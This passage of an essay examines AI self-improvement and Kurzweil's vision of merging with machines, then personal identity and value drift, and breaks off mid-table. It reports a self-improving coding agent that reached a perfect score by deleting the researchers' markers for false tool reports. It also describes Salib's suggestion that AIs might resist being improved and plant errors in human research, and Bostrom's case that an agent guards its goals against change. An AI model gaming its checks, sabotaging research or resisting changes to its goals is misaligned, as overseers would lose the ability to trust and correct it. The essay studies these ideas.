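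Salib argues that whether an AI stops improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the risk of doing so, and aligning an improved version. Aligning here means giving the improved version the same goals as the original.

| Order in which the abilities arrive | What Salib expects |
|---|---|
| Recognizing the risk comes first | No self-improvement until the AI can also align the result |
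| Improving itself, then recognizing the risk, then aligning | Some self-improvement, then a pause |
| Aligning comes before recognizing the risk | Self-improvement without a pause |

He thinks the first row is most likely, because ordinary people can understand the risk, only a few experts can improve the most advanced AI, and nobody knows how to align it reliably. He predicted that progress would level off once AI reached roughly human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say".

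The argument fails if the AI can check its successor. Replying to critics on the AI Alignment Forum as petersalib, he accepts that an AI might be able to predict a change in its values and stop just before it happened, but doubts that most could. The argument also fails if the AI has no stake in its own survival and can pass on what it does care about. An AI that wanted as many bent paper clips as possible, whoever bent them, would make way for a more productive successor with the same goal. An AI that did not mind its goals changing would have even less reason to hesitate. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that such indifference need not be irrational, because an agent that drops a goal is not failing to pursue a goal it still has.

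Above all, the AIs may have no say in whether they are improved. Salib suggests that they could cooperate to resist, and even sabotage human research by planting errors in the data. But he concedes in a footnote that people might improve AI using systems that have no grasp of their own goals, and that his argument doesn't cover these. The systems that have actually improved themselves are closer to this kind than to the paper-clip maker that is wary of self-improvement.

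### A program that rewrites itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, is a coding agent that edits its own code. A coding agent is a language model plus the software that lets it read files, change them and run commands. The system starts with one simple agent in an archive and repeats these steps:

1. It picks an agent from the archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants.
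2. A language model reads the records of tasks that the agent failed and proposes a new feature.
3. The agent adds the feature to its own code.
4. The new version attempts a set of programming tasks, which gives it a score.
5. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The last step matters because a change that hurts performance at first can lead to something better. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a test built from real faults in public software, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Useful changes included more precise tools for viewing and editing files, and making several attempts and choosing the best.

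The language model inside the agent stayed the same, so the gains are more like the violinist getting a new instrument than practicing. The researchers also chose the test and wrote the loop. In a separate experiment, they asked the system to stop its agents from reporting results from tools they had never run. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect these false reports.

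Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves the software around the model and, indirectly, the model itself. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* reports that AlphaEvolve made one piece of code used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by about 1%. Those figures imply that even if the code had become instantaneous, training would have been only about 5% shorter. AlphaEvolve therefore shows that an AI can speed up the making of its successor, and also why such a loop need not lead to runaway improvement.

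### AI building AI in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. The share was under 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and 1% in March, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, so nearly all of the rise took about five months. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, and about 30,000 agents were active on the company's main internal platform at any one time. Claude did not work without people in any of the areas that Anthropic measured.

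Choosing what to try next may be the part of research that people keep longest, but Claude is getting better at that too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test that used difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

Google DeepMind was more cautious about its own work. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) summarizes the safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released to the public in October. AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, and the share of code changes that staff handed over completely to agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. The other 88% or so needed a person to steer or contribute. But DeepMind found no significant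 speed-up in its research as a whole. Its index of Gemini's abilities rose about 30% faster after April 1 than before (0.118 points a month, compared with 0.091), but the difference was not statistically significant.

Yet at the end of November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI's help in building its successors was driving the recent leap in the company's models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). The two statements are easier to reconcile than they look. DeepMind released three more Gemini 4 models after Argon, so Kavukcuoglu had later results to draw on. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* notes that he also credited much of the improvement to investments and decisions made six or seven months earlier. And AI can do a large share of the work without speeding up the whole process very much if the remaining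 work is the bottleneck.

Salib's plateau has not appeared, but this doesn't test his argument, because the AIs were not deciding whether to continue. According to Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı*, agents at DeepMind run experiments and examine the results, while researchers set the goals and decide which ideas to pursue.

### Doing it and wanting to

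All these systems can improve AI, but none of these results shows a drive to do so, because improvement was the assigned task. Zhang's agent rewrote itself because the loop prompted it to, and AlphaEvolve looked for faster code because someone had written a test that rewarded speed. If an agent instructed only to sell shoes began to upgrade itself because it expected a more capable version to sell more, that would be a drive in Omohundro's sense.

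Psychologists left students alone with puzzles to see whether they would work on them unprompted. An equivalent test for an AI would give it spare computing time and access to its own code, with no request to change anything. The result would be harder to interpret, because a language model learns from human writing, much of it about people trying to better themselves. It might start upgrading itself because characters in its position usually do. But people also pick up ambitions from those around them, and we usually still consider those ambitions their own.

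For now, Kurzweil can say that people have a drive that today's machines have not clearly shown. This defense works only with his first formulation, in which the drive is inherent in humans. In his second, being human means belonging to a striving civilization, whose members need not all strive. Claude already does a substantial part of that civilization's work on AI, so if taking part is enough, Claude would count as human before anyone has merged with it. Requiring each member to want to improve would exclude people who are content as they are.

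Kurzweil's best reply is that machines got the drive to self-improve from us. People built them, trained them on human writing and told them to improve, so their striving is a continuation of ours. This account of their origins is right about every machine so far. But once people have passed the drive on to machines, it no longer distinguishes people from them. And if Omohundro is even partly right, machines with ambitious goals would develop the drive no matter who built them. Our machines would then be connected to us by their descent from us, and the drive would add nothing to that connection.

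If we identified the human part of a merged mind by its drive to self-improve, we might even pick the machine part. Most of the Americans in Pew's survey did not want a brain chip for faster thinking. If someone who feels that way already had a machine part with a long and difficult task to finish, the machine part could seek the next upgrade while the biological part wanted to wait.

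## Being the same person after enhancement

The being that woke up after the next upgrade might be human by Kurzweil's definition but not be the person who went to sleep. Being the same kind of thing is different from being the same individual. Identical twins, for example, are the same kind of thing but are two people. In the fairy tale, the prince who turns into a frog becomes a different kind of thing but remains the same individual.

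People also use "the same person" more loosely. Someone who says a friend hasn't been the same person since the divorce means that the friend's character has changed, not that the friend is literally someone else.

Anyone considering merging with a machine needs to know whether they would survive to benefit from it. If they wouldn't, the merger might still give humanity a gifted new member, but that member would be a different person from the one who paid for it.

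### Kurzweil's dilemma

Kurzweil describes this problem as clearly as most of his critics. *This is your brain on neural implants* (2012), an extract from his book *How to Create a Mind*, compares two procedures. In one, somebody scans your brain while you sleep and uses the data to build a nonbiological double, "You 2". In the morning the double talks about your life as its own and says it likes its new body. Your friends might be content if you now disappeared, but you would probably object. Kurzweil concludes that You 2 is conscious but somebody else.

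In the other procedure, surgeons replace a small part of your brain with an artificial unit. Your memory improves and you still feel like yourself, so you have more parts replaced, until nothing of the old brain is left. There was never a second you, and Kurzweil concludes that you still exist.

He then points out that both procedures produce the same thing, an artificial brain with your pattern. If the scanning team had also disposed of your old brain, nobody could tell from the result which procedure you had undergone. Kurzweil's reasoning therefore contains three plausible statements that can't all be true:

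1. A copy made while you are alive is not you, and destroying you afterwards would not turn it into you.
2. The person who results from replacing your brain part by part is you.
3. The two results are alike in everything that settles who they are.

In *Who am I?*, Kurzweil (2002) kept statements 1 and 3 and gave up 2, writing that gradual replacement "also means the end of me". But he believed his body was constantly replacing its own matter, so he had to ask whether someone else was constantly taking his place. He left the question open, and it is still open in *Who am I + What am I*, a lightly edited version on his website dated 2023. The 2012 extract starts from the same cases but argues that gradual replacement won't end anybody's life, because natural turnover doesn't.

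The 2012 conclusion is easier to accept, but it requires Kurzweil to give up statement 3, and in the same extract he calls the two results "entirely equivalent". If replacement preserves you and copying doesn't, the difference must lie in how each result came about. That is a reasonable belief, but it means that no one could tell who a merged being is by examining it, however thoroughly, without also knowing its history.

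The body's natural replacement of its own material is a weaker precedent for enhancement than Kurzweil suggests. He writes that people are completely replaced in a matter of months, but most neurons in the cortex carry DNA about as old as the person. The body also replaces its molecules with others of the same kind and stays alive throughout, while the surgeons Kurzweil imagines replace living tissue with something else. Whether that difference matters depends on what a person is.

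### A person as a pattern

Kurzweil's answer is patternism, the view that a person is a pattern of information that persists while its matter changes. He compares himself to the shape water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The philosopher Susan Schneider is the best-known critic of the idea that people could merge with AI and survive. In *Future Minds* (2008), she describes patternism as an updated form of an older theory that people consist of their memories and overall psychology.

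Patternism explains why losing a few molecules does no harm, but a pattern can exist in two places at once. Schneider discusses Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan* in Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an extract from her book *Artificial You*. The novel's hero, Jake Sullivan, has an inoperable brain tumor and pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He expects to wake up in the android but wakes up in the scanner, still with the tumor. If having Jake's pattern were enough to be Jake, he and the android would be the same person, but only one of them goes to the moon to die.

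A bold patternist could accept this. In *How Philosophy of Mind can Shape the Future*, Schneider and Pete Mandik describe Mandik's suggestion that a mind might be abstract in the way a novel is, remaining one story however many copies are printed. Schneider replies that minds, unlike stories and equations, exist at particular times and cause things to happen. She says a mind is at most one particular run of a program, so two runs would be two minds.

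The comparison with a novel raises another problem for Kurzweil. If an author rewrites a chapter, the result is a different text, so someone who was strictly a pattern would cease to exist at the first upgrade. Kurzweil avoids this by saying that the pattern changes slowly, but then something must have one pattern today and another tomorrow, and he doesn't say what it is.

Schneider considers adding the condition that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time. The Jake who climbs out of the scanner meets it, and the android doesn't. This would give Kurzweil both verdicts he wants, but it rules out surviving by being scanned and copied, which many transhumanists hope to do. It also leaves open how far a pattern can change before the person becomes somebody else.

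### What the rival accounts allow

Philosophers have several other accounts of what a person is, and they disagree about which procedures a person would survive.

| What a person is | An implant added to a working brain | Gradual replacement of the brain | A scanned copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chain of linked psychological states | Survives, if the chain holds | Survives, if the chain holds | Survives on some versions, if there is only one successor |
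| A living animal | Survives | May survive while the body lives, but not as a wholly artificial being | Does not survive |
| A particular brain | Survives | Does not survive | Does not survive |
| A soul | Survives if the soul stays | Survives if the soul stays | Survives if the soul moves |

Some philosophers and many Buddhists hold that there is no self. On that view, nobody survives even a night's sleep in the sense that worries Jake, so people can decide about upgrades on other grounds.

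John Locke began the psychological tradition in the 1690s by tying identity to memory. Thomas Reid replied in 1785 with a story that Schneider uses against patternism. A boy is flogged for stealing fruit from an orchard. As a young officer he captures an enemy flag, and he still remembers the flogging. As an old general he remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. If remembering someone's experiences were what made you that person, the general would be the officer and the officer would be the boy, but the general would not be the boy. Later theorists repaired this by requiring only a chain of memories and other psychological links, so the general needn't remember the boy's experiences if he has enough direct links with someone who has enough direct links with the boy. The repair is logically sound, but it allows the two ends of a long chain to have almost nothing in common.

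Eric Olson defends animalism, the biological view that each of us is an organism. In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, he describes the transhumanist hope that people could escape hunger, disease and aging by ceasing to be biological. *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism* (2022) questions whether a human being could get into a computer through a transfer of information alone. This doubt is easy to share if we are animals, because sending a complete description of an animal does not move the animal.

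Animalism has the advantage of easily explaining how each of us was once a fetus with no memories. Its main difficulty is with brain transplants. If surgeons moved the thinking part of your brain into another body, most people would expect you to go with it, but an animalist has to say that you would stay behind, as you would if you had donated a kidney. Francescotti (2021) describes another conflict. Many people think they could survive the slow replacement of their organic parts with inorganic ones, but an animal apparently has to be at least largely organic.

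If animalism is right, a person is a whole organism and could survive the early stages of merging with machines. A patient with an artificial brain in a living body could be the same animal, much as a patient with an artificial heart is, provided that the device kept the body alive. Only the later stages of Kurzweil's plan, in which people leave biology behind, would clearly end the person's existence.

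### Dave's hundred months

David Chalmers, who invented Otto and his notebook with Andy Clark, defends gradual replacement in *Mind Uploading* (2014). He imagines a man named Dave who has 1% of his brain replaced each month by circuits that do exactly what the old tissue did. After 100 months, none of Dave's old brain is left.

Chalmers first asks whether Dave would still be conscious. Dave's consciousness could vanish at some step, fade over many steps, or stay. If it vanished, replacing one tiny component, perhaps a single neuron, would have ended a full mental life. If it faded, Dave might at some stage see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed, because his circuits would still produce the same reports. Chalmers thinks consciousness is far more likely to stay. Someone who thinks consciousness requires living tissue could reply that we should expect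 a person with a half-replaced brain to be badly mistaken about their own experience. That reply is consistent but unattractive, because we would have to disbelieve Dave even though he behaved just as he always had.

The argument about identity starts with Dave after one month, who is surely still Dave. Replacing another 1% of his brain surely can't turn him into another person. Identity is transitive (if *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*, then *a* = *c*), so the Dave of month 100 is the original Dave. Chalmers then speeds the process up, from months to hours, minutes and seconds. If Dave survives at every speed, he would also survive having his whole brain replaced at once, which is hard to distinguish from making a copy and destroying the original.

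Chalmers also gives an argument for the opposite conclusion. Suppose a scanner copies Dave without hurting him. The copy, DigiDave, isn't Dave, because Dave is still there. It is hard to see how killing Dave could turn DigiDave into him.

The two arguments can't both be sound. Chalmers thinks the best reply to the argument from copying is that Dave divides, and in a sense survives as both successors. The best reply to the argument from speeding up is that the intermediate stages matter. A ship remains the same ship if its owners replace one plank at a time, but a replica built from scratch is a new ship, even if the old one sinks on the day the replica is launched. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading. He leans toward thinking they would also survive destructive uploading, but he would hesitate to try it.

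Joseph Corabi and Schneider object that uploading would make a person jump from one place to another without passing through the places in between, which physical objects don't do. In *The Singularity*, a reply to his critics, Chalmers answers that a university can move to another town in this way, by decree. He adds that gradual uploading involves no jump, because the new parts work alongside the old ones throughout. The second reply is more convincing, because few people think they persist in the way universities do.

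Even if Chalmers is right, his argument doesn't cover all the changes Kurzweil describes. Dave's circuits do exactly what his neurons did, so after 100 months he has a new brain but the same mind, no cleverer than before. Kurzweil's patient gets a better memory along the way, and later much more. Chalmers discusses enhancement in only a few lines, where he says it is reasonable to count the original person as surviving if each stage has enough psychological continuity with the previous one. But small changes to a mind can add up, even when each is harmless.

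### Ending the person who chose to merge

Schneider's main warning is that people who enhance themselves radically may end their own lives without knowing it. The person who woke up after the operation would remember signing the consent form and be delighted with the result, even if the operation had killed the original patient and created a new person.

In *Future Minds*, Schneider supports this with the case of an astronaut whose brain is scanned and destroyed by a machine, which then builds an exact duplicate on a distant planet. If the machine had left the original alive, the duplicate would plainly have been someone else, and Schneider thinks that whether the original survives can't affect who the duplicate is. She then imagines doctors replacing 1% of a person's neurons at each visit. The patient is still the same person after the first 1%, but at 100% resembles the duplicate, with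 the old pattern in new matter. Since no percentage in between could mark the change, she concludes that something is deeply wrong with patternism.

The same reasoning as in this last step would show that something is deeply wrong with the idea of baldness, since no particular number of hairs separates bald men from the rest. We don't conclude that about baldness, and being the same person may simply have borderline cases too. But vagueness is much harder to accept about one's own survival than about hair. A patient deciding about the thirtieth upgrade wants to know whether they will wake up, and would find it strange to hear from a surgeon that it's a borderline case.

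Her examples of changes to the mind are a bigger problem for Kurzweil than the replaced neurons. She asks whether a person would survive getting a chip to expand working memory for law school, or gaining a new sense such as echolocation. Erasing a few bad chess habits seems harmless, unlike erasing a whole childhood, but patternism doesn't specify where between them the danger begins. Most enhancements that would lead to superintelligence probably lie in that middle range.

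Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, recommend what Schneider calls "metaphysical humility". They want regulators to require that buyers of brain enhancements learn about the dispute over whether an enhanced person is still the same person, much as patients see a counselor before genetic testing. This would be better than leaving the explanation to the manufacturer. But a genetic counselor can give a patient probabilities, whereas nobody can estimate the chance that a happy, healthy customer who remembers the buyer's childhood is not the buyer.

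### Fifty upgrades

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines surgeons moving each half of your brain into a new body. Both patients wake up with your memories and character. They can't both be you, because they are two people. Yet if only one of the operations had worked, most of us would say that you had survived, and it would be odd if the success of the second operation killed you. Parfit concludes that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity, rather than identity. Connectedness means direct links, such as remembering an earlier experience, acting on an earlier intention, or keeping a belief or character trait. Continuity means overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Unlike identity, which is all or nothing, connectedness comes in degrees.

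Suppose each upgrade preserves 95% of the direct links to the original person, and the losses are independent, so a link that survived earlier upgrades is no safer in the next one. After *n* upgrades, the remaining share is 0.95ⁿ.

| Upgrades | Share of the original links that remains |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 13 | 51% |
| 14 | 49% |
| 30 | 21% |
| 50 | 8% |

Every version is strongly linked to the one before, so on the repaired psychological account version 50 is the same person as the original. But only about 8% of the original links are left. Version 50 may have as many memories and plans as anybody, but most of them began after the upgrades started. If "strongly connected" means having at least half of the links, the original is strongly connected to version 13 but not to version 14, although nothing special happened at the fourteenth upgrade. Parfit would say that the original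 has less and less reason to look forward to the later versions' lives as their own, not that anybody died at that upgrade.

Direct links to an earlier self also fade in ordinary life. A woman of 70 may have very few with herself at 7, yet nobody mourns the child as if she had died. So the pace of enhancement matters. At one upgrade a year, the direct links would take half a century to fall to 8%, but at one a month they would take just over four years. Kurzweil expects change to accelerate, which makes the faster schedule more relevant. Small upgrades keep the chain intact, but they preserve connectedness only if they also come slowly or leave the important links alone.

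They might well do so, because the assumption that losses are independent is pessimistic. If engineers could protect a fifth of the links completely, about 26% would remain after 50 upgrades, and the share would never fall below 20%. Machines could also restore lost links. Turner and Schneider discuss lifelogs, which are records from wearable cameras that take pictures all day, and argue that recovering forgotten memories could strengthen psychological continuity. They are less sure that lifelogs help on the narrative view, which holds that people are partly constituted by the stories they construct about their own lives, because the device may end up composing the story. Recordings are better at restoring memories than aims. If a man of 90 watches a film of himself at 20 vowing to become a priest, he learns that he made the vow, but the film doesn't make him want to become a priest again.

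There is some evidence that people care about their future selves roughly as Parfit recommends. In 2011, Daniel Bartels and Oleg Urminsky had students about to graduate read that graduation would either change the core of their identity or leave it intact. Those who expected a bigger change were less willing to wait for a larger reward. This shows that people care more about a future self they feel more connected to, though it doesn't show that they should.

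Chalmers suspects that people care about links of memory and character because they take them as signs of a deeper fact, that they themselves will still be there. Someone who stops believing in that fact loses the reason to care about the links. He admits that he couldn't stop caring about his own future whatever the arguments showed. If he is right, Parfit's view offers less comfort than it seems to, since keeping 95% of the links would give someone no more reason for selfish hope than keeping 8%.

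### Two minds become one

Kurzweil also imagines people merging with each other, which none of these numbers covers. In *Dialog from Chapter 7 of "The Singularity is Near"*, a woman called Molly speaks from 2104, when she is no longer biological. She says that when she is in the mood, she can combine her thought patterns with someone else's and create "a merged identity". The Molly of 2004 answers that people already do this and call it falling in love.

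Lovers remain two people, however. Suppose Molly and Ben combined permanently into one being. If that being were both Molly and Ben, then Molly would be Ben, and she isn't. If each contributed equally, there would be no reason to say that only one of them had survived. So if survival requires identity, neither survives.

Parfit's approach gives a gentler answer. In a 1971 paper, he imagines fusing with someone whose traits he knows. He likes the architect Palladio and plans to visit Venice, while the other person likes the painter Giotto and plans to visit Padua, so the resulting person will have both tastes and both plans. He also hates red hair and always votes Labour, while the other loves red hair and always votes Conservative, so the resulting person will be indifferent to red hair and have no settled vote. Each of them survives in part, and whether the fusion is worthwhile depends on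 which traits cancel out. Someone might accept having no settled vote in order to gain an interest in painting, but few people would want their love for their children averaged with a stranger's indifference.

Molly's mergers seem to be temporary. When she and Ben separate again, each resulting being might have memories and habits from both. Their friends could presumably tell them apart by their hardware, but it is far from obvious that hardware is what made her Molly.

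This case could also arise when a person joins with a machine. A chip that only stores memories adds to one person's mind, but a system that already pursues its own aims is more like Ben, so joining with it would be a fusion. If its aims conflicted with the person's and the machine part doubled in power every year, the compromises would probably not stay even for long.

### What people count as the same person

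In *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols reported five experiments on which changes lead people to say that someone is no longer the same person. In one, participants read about a man who had a partial brain transplant after an accident. Depending on the version, he lost his ability to recognize objects, his memories of his life, his conscience, or something else. Participants were least inclined to call him the same man when he had lost his conscience. Other experiments asked about drugs that would alter a single trait and about meeting an old friend after many years. Across the five experiments, moral traits mattered most. Memories also mattered, especially emotional ones and those of a person's own life, while perception and basic thinking skills mattered about as little as physical traits.

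Imagined brain transplants are far from anyone's experience, so in 2015 the same researchers surveyed 248 people who had a relative with one of three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often damages moral behavior early, Alzheimer's disease mainly damages memory at first, and ALS mainly affects movement. Relatives rated the patient's symptoms and answered questions such as whether the patient seemed like a stranger. Patients with frontotemporal dementia seemed the most changed. Moral decline was the main predictor of seeming like a different person, while memory loss had no measurable effect. Both ratings came from the same relative, and a daughter whose father has become cruel may rate him worse on everything. Even so, the result counts against Locke's view that memory is mostly what makes someone the same person.

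Whether a change is for the better or worse also matters. Kevin Tobia (2015) adapted the story of Phineas Gage, a railroad foreman who survived an iron rod going through his skull in 1848 and whose friends said he was "no longer Gage". Some participants read that a kind man became cruel after the accident, and others read that a cruel man became kind. The two changes were the same size, but participants were more inclined to say the man was no longer the same person when he had become cruel.

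If this holds for enhancement, people who became colder would seem to have been replaced, while those who became kinder would still seem to be themselves. This fits young people's reluctance to take drugs that would alter their most fundamental traits. But the participants may not have been judging whether one individual had ceased to exist and another had begun, since that can't depend on whether we approve of the change. Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argued in 2018 that such studies measure how similar someone seems to their former self, not whether they are numerically the same. Everyday behavior supports their argument. A wife who says her husband is a different man since his illness still visits him in the hospital and doesn't believe she has been widowed.

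### Patients with stimulators

Deep brain stimulation gives a more direct test, because it changes living people's brains with a device. Michael Schüpbach and colleagues (2006) interviewed 29 people with Parkinson's disease before surgery and 18 to 24 months after. Their movement had improved a great deal, but 19 of them reported feeling strange or unfamiliar to themselves. In *I Miss Being Me* (2017), Frederic Gilbert and colleagues interviewed 17 people with Parkinson's, some of whom also described feeling estranged. But when Sanneke de Haan and colleagues (2017) interviewed 18 people who had received stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder, some felt that the treatment had made them more themselves, because the disorder no longer controlled their lives.

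Researchers disagree about how common such changes are. Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen (2018) reviewed the literature and argued that ethicists had created a "bubble", with many papers about personality change resting on a few first-hand studies and striking cases. Jonathan Pugh and colleagues replied that the review weakened the claim without refuting it, since a shortage of good evidence doesn't show that the changes are rare. Both points seem right. Studies with a few dozen volunteers can show that such changes happen, but not how often. The stimulator's effect is also hard to isolate, because Parkinson's itself alters mood and motivation, doctors usually reduce patients' medication after surgery, and someone who suddenly recovers from years of illness has to get used to a new life.

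In 2004, doctors described a Dutch case that shows how much a person's character can change while their identity stays the same. A man with Parkinson's could move well but became manic and reckless when his brain stimulator was on, and was lucid but bedridden when it was off. His doctors asked him to choose while it was off, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. They treated him as one man deciding about his own future, although he differed more between the two states than many people differ from their neighbors.

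Removing a device can also feel like losing oneself. Gilbert and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people with epilepsy who had tested an implant that warned them of coming seizures. One woman relied on the warnings so much that she saw the device as part of who she was. When the device's maker ran out of money, surgeons removed the implant, and she said she had lost herself. Kurzweil's account of gradual replacement covers only the addition of parts. If a working implant can become part of a person, as he believes, then removing it could destroy some of that person, and a bankrupt company's creditors may be the ones who decide whether to remove it.

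### Asking the survivor

None of these patients doubted that they were the ones who had had the operation. But merged people couldn't settle the question of identity by telling us that they had survived. Jake's android and the Jake in the scanner would both say that they had. As Turner and Schneider point out, a copy has the original's memories and will believe that it is the original. They think researchers might be able to test whether artificial parts support consciousness by replacing some of a patient's neurons and asking what the patient still experiences, but they can't see how to devise a similar test for identity.

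Agreement among uploaded people that they had survived would prove little either. Chalmers predicts that once people have friends who have gradually uploaded, they will find the belief that the process kills faintly ridiculous. He may be right, but they would find it just as ridiculous if it were true. Mandik adds an evolutionary reason to distrust such agreement. Minds that don't worry about whether copying preserves them will make more copies of themselves, so they may come to outnumber cautious minds whether or not anybody survives the copying.

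Philosophers have no consensus on this. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which Chalmers reports, 38% accepted or leaned toward the view that people would survive teleportation into new matter, and 31% toward the view that they would die. Their answers tended to follow their theories of personal identity, with 67% of those who favored a psychological view choosing survival and 70% of those who favored a biological view choosing death. In the 2020 survey, 54% thought uploading would be death and 27% thought people would survive it.

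Judgments are much better evidence about how other people would treat a merged person. Spouses, friends and courts will have to decide from what they can observe whether a marriage, a promise or a debt still holds. The dementia study suggests that a man who came back from his fiftieth upgrade with all his memories, his ambition and a superhuman gift for mathematics, but without his conscience, would probably strike his family as a stranger.

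## Values that might carry over, and values that might not

Kurzweil does not expect merged people to lose their consciences. In chapter 7 of his 2005 book, he tells Bill Gates that people need a new religion, which should keep respect for consciousness from traditional religion and the importance of knowledge from the arts and sciences. He says hurting people is wrong because they suffer, and destroying their property is wrong mainly for the same reason. By knowledge he means information that has meaning for conscious beings, such as music, literature and science. He also writes that evolution moves toward greater beauty, creativity and love.

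If all this survived merger, the strong reading of his claim, that our descendants would share only the drive to self-improve with us, would be false. But both principles depend on consciousness, and Kurzweil thinks no objective test can show who has it. He also admits that people apply the first principle unevenly, since they pass laws against cruelty to animals but seem to overlook factory farms. Merged beings could still respect consciousness in general while treating unmerged people the way we treat pigs on those farms.

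### Kurzweil's reasons for optimism

Kurzweil argues that our mostly nonbiological descendants will be vastly more intelligent "and so" will show the best of human thought far more often. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. This is a reason to doubt Kurzweil's "and so". By intelligence Bostrom means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, and a system could use that skill to count the grains of sand on a Philippine island or to write symphonies. The thesis is about what is possible, so it doesn't show that merged people would come to value counting sand, but it does suggest that a merged mind that had lost its love of music wouldn't regain it just by becoming more intelligent.

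Kurzweil also argues, in chapter 8, that technology will embody widespread human values if it develops in small steps, each "subject to market acceptance". Customers reject products they dislike, but they judge a product by how it serves them now. A memory implant could sell well for twenty years before anyone noticed that its users had stopped visiting their parents. By then, the people deciding whether to buy the next model wouldn't miss the visits.

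He adds that AI will be so deeply embedded in our bodies and brains that it "will reflect our values because it will be us". But part of a person can conflict with their values, as a craving for cigarettes does in a smoker who badly wants to quit.

By the end of the chapter he is less confident. He says the best strategy for powerful AI is to foster liberty, tolerance, and respect for knowledge and diversity in society today. He concedes that this is vague, but he thinks no purely technical safeguard would work, because a greater intelligence will always find a way around a lesser one's precautions. Once nothing biological remains, he writes, "it is to be hoped that our values will remain influential", an influence he took for granted when he talked to Gates.

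### Why an agent would guard its values

A better argument comes from the theory of rational agents. Suppose a doctor offers a mother a pill that would make her blissfully happy but indifferent to her daughter. She would be glad afterwards that she had taken it, but she would refuse it because she judges it by what she cares about now.

Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them. He calls this goal-content integrity and thinks it is in a sense even more fundamental than survival. Software that could copy itself, swap memories and download skills might have little reason to preserve any particular body or set of memories, so keeping the same goals could become a key part of its survival. Goal-content integrity is also why Omohundro expected self-improving machines to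 be careful and Salib expected them to hold back.

If merged people reasoned like the mother, they would check every upgrade against what they love, and some of their values could last as long as their lineage did. Bostrom describes four situations in which an agent might change its final aims on purpose:

- Other agents can see its aims and will only deal with partners they trust, so it makes keeping its promises a final aim.
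- Other agents want it to have different aims, and it has reason to please them (or to annoy them).
- It wants to become a different kind of agent, such as one that acts from compassion.
- An aim costs more to store than it is worth, because the situations in which it would make a difference hardly ever arise.

Merged people could easily be in any of these situations. The last is the least dramatic, and perhaps the most worrying for that reason. A man who hasn't sung his grandmother's songs for forty years may still care that somebody remembers them. If he paid a monthly fee for his memory, he might delete that concern during a routine cleanup.

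### Why people don't fit the argument

The mother knows exactly what she values and what the pill would do, but people usually know neither. Bostrom observes that humans often seem happy to let their values drift, and suggests this may often be because they don't know precisely what those values are. Value drift is change over time in what a person, lineage or civilization cares about, whether or not anyone chose it. Some apparent drift is discovery, as when a lawyer retrains as a nurse and finds she had wanted this all along.

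But people also knowingly change the values themselves. Bostrom's example is someone who decides to have a child. They may predict they will come to value the child for its own sake, even though they don't particularly like children now. One explanation is that they want to become someone who cares about another person in that way.

Values also conflict, so one value can lead a person to accept a change that weakens another. Imagine a scientist who wants to finish her life's work and to be a good friend. Because the work matters so much to her, she accepts an upgrade that improves her concentration but slightly reduces her interest in other people. She then cares a little less about her friends, so she has less reason to refuse the next upgrade of this kind.

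The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that people can foresee such changes well enough to choose in the usual rational way. *Transformative Experience* (2014) begins with an offer to become a vampire. Your friends have all accepted, and they tell you it is wonderful but that you can't understand it while you are human. Decision theory requires you to estimate how good each outcome would be for you, but you can't know what it is like to be a vampire until you are one. Becoming one will also change your preferences, so it is unclear which preferences to use. Paul thinks having a first child is like this. She suggests that people facing such a choice ask instead whether they want to discover who they will become.

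Some of her critics reply that we can rely on other people's experience, as when would-be parents read surveys of how satisfied parents are. That is sensible advice about children, since billions of people have had them, but nobody has yet had the upgrades Kurzweil describes. Even the first reports will come from people whose standards the upgrade may have changed. For example, someone who no longer cares about her old friends will honestly report that she doesn't miss them.

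### Thirty small steps

Merging gradually may not avoid Paul's problem. A person can imagine one small change fairly well, but a series of small changes can produce a result that nobody would have chosen.

Suppose each upgrade is worth 1 point to the person who takes it, and also shifts their priorities by one notch. By their present standards, a one-notch shift costs very little, because someone who cares slightly less about her friends still does almost everything for them that she did before. Larger shifts cost disproportionately more, since she begins to neglect her friends and eventually drops them. Let a shift of *d* notches cost 0.1 × *d*² points. By the values of the original person, *n* upgrades are then worth

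*n* − 0.1 × *n*².

| Upgrades | Gains | Cost of the shift | Total by the original person's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | +0.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | +2.5 |
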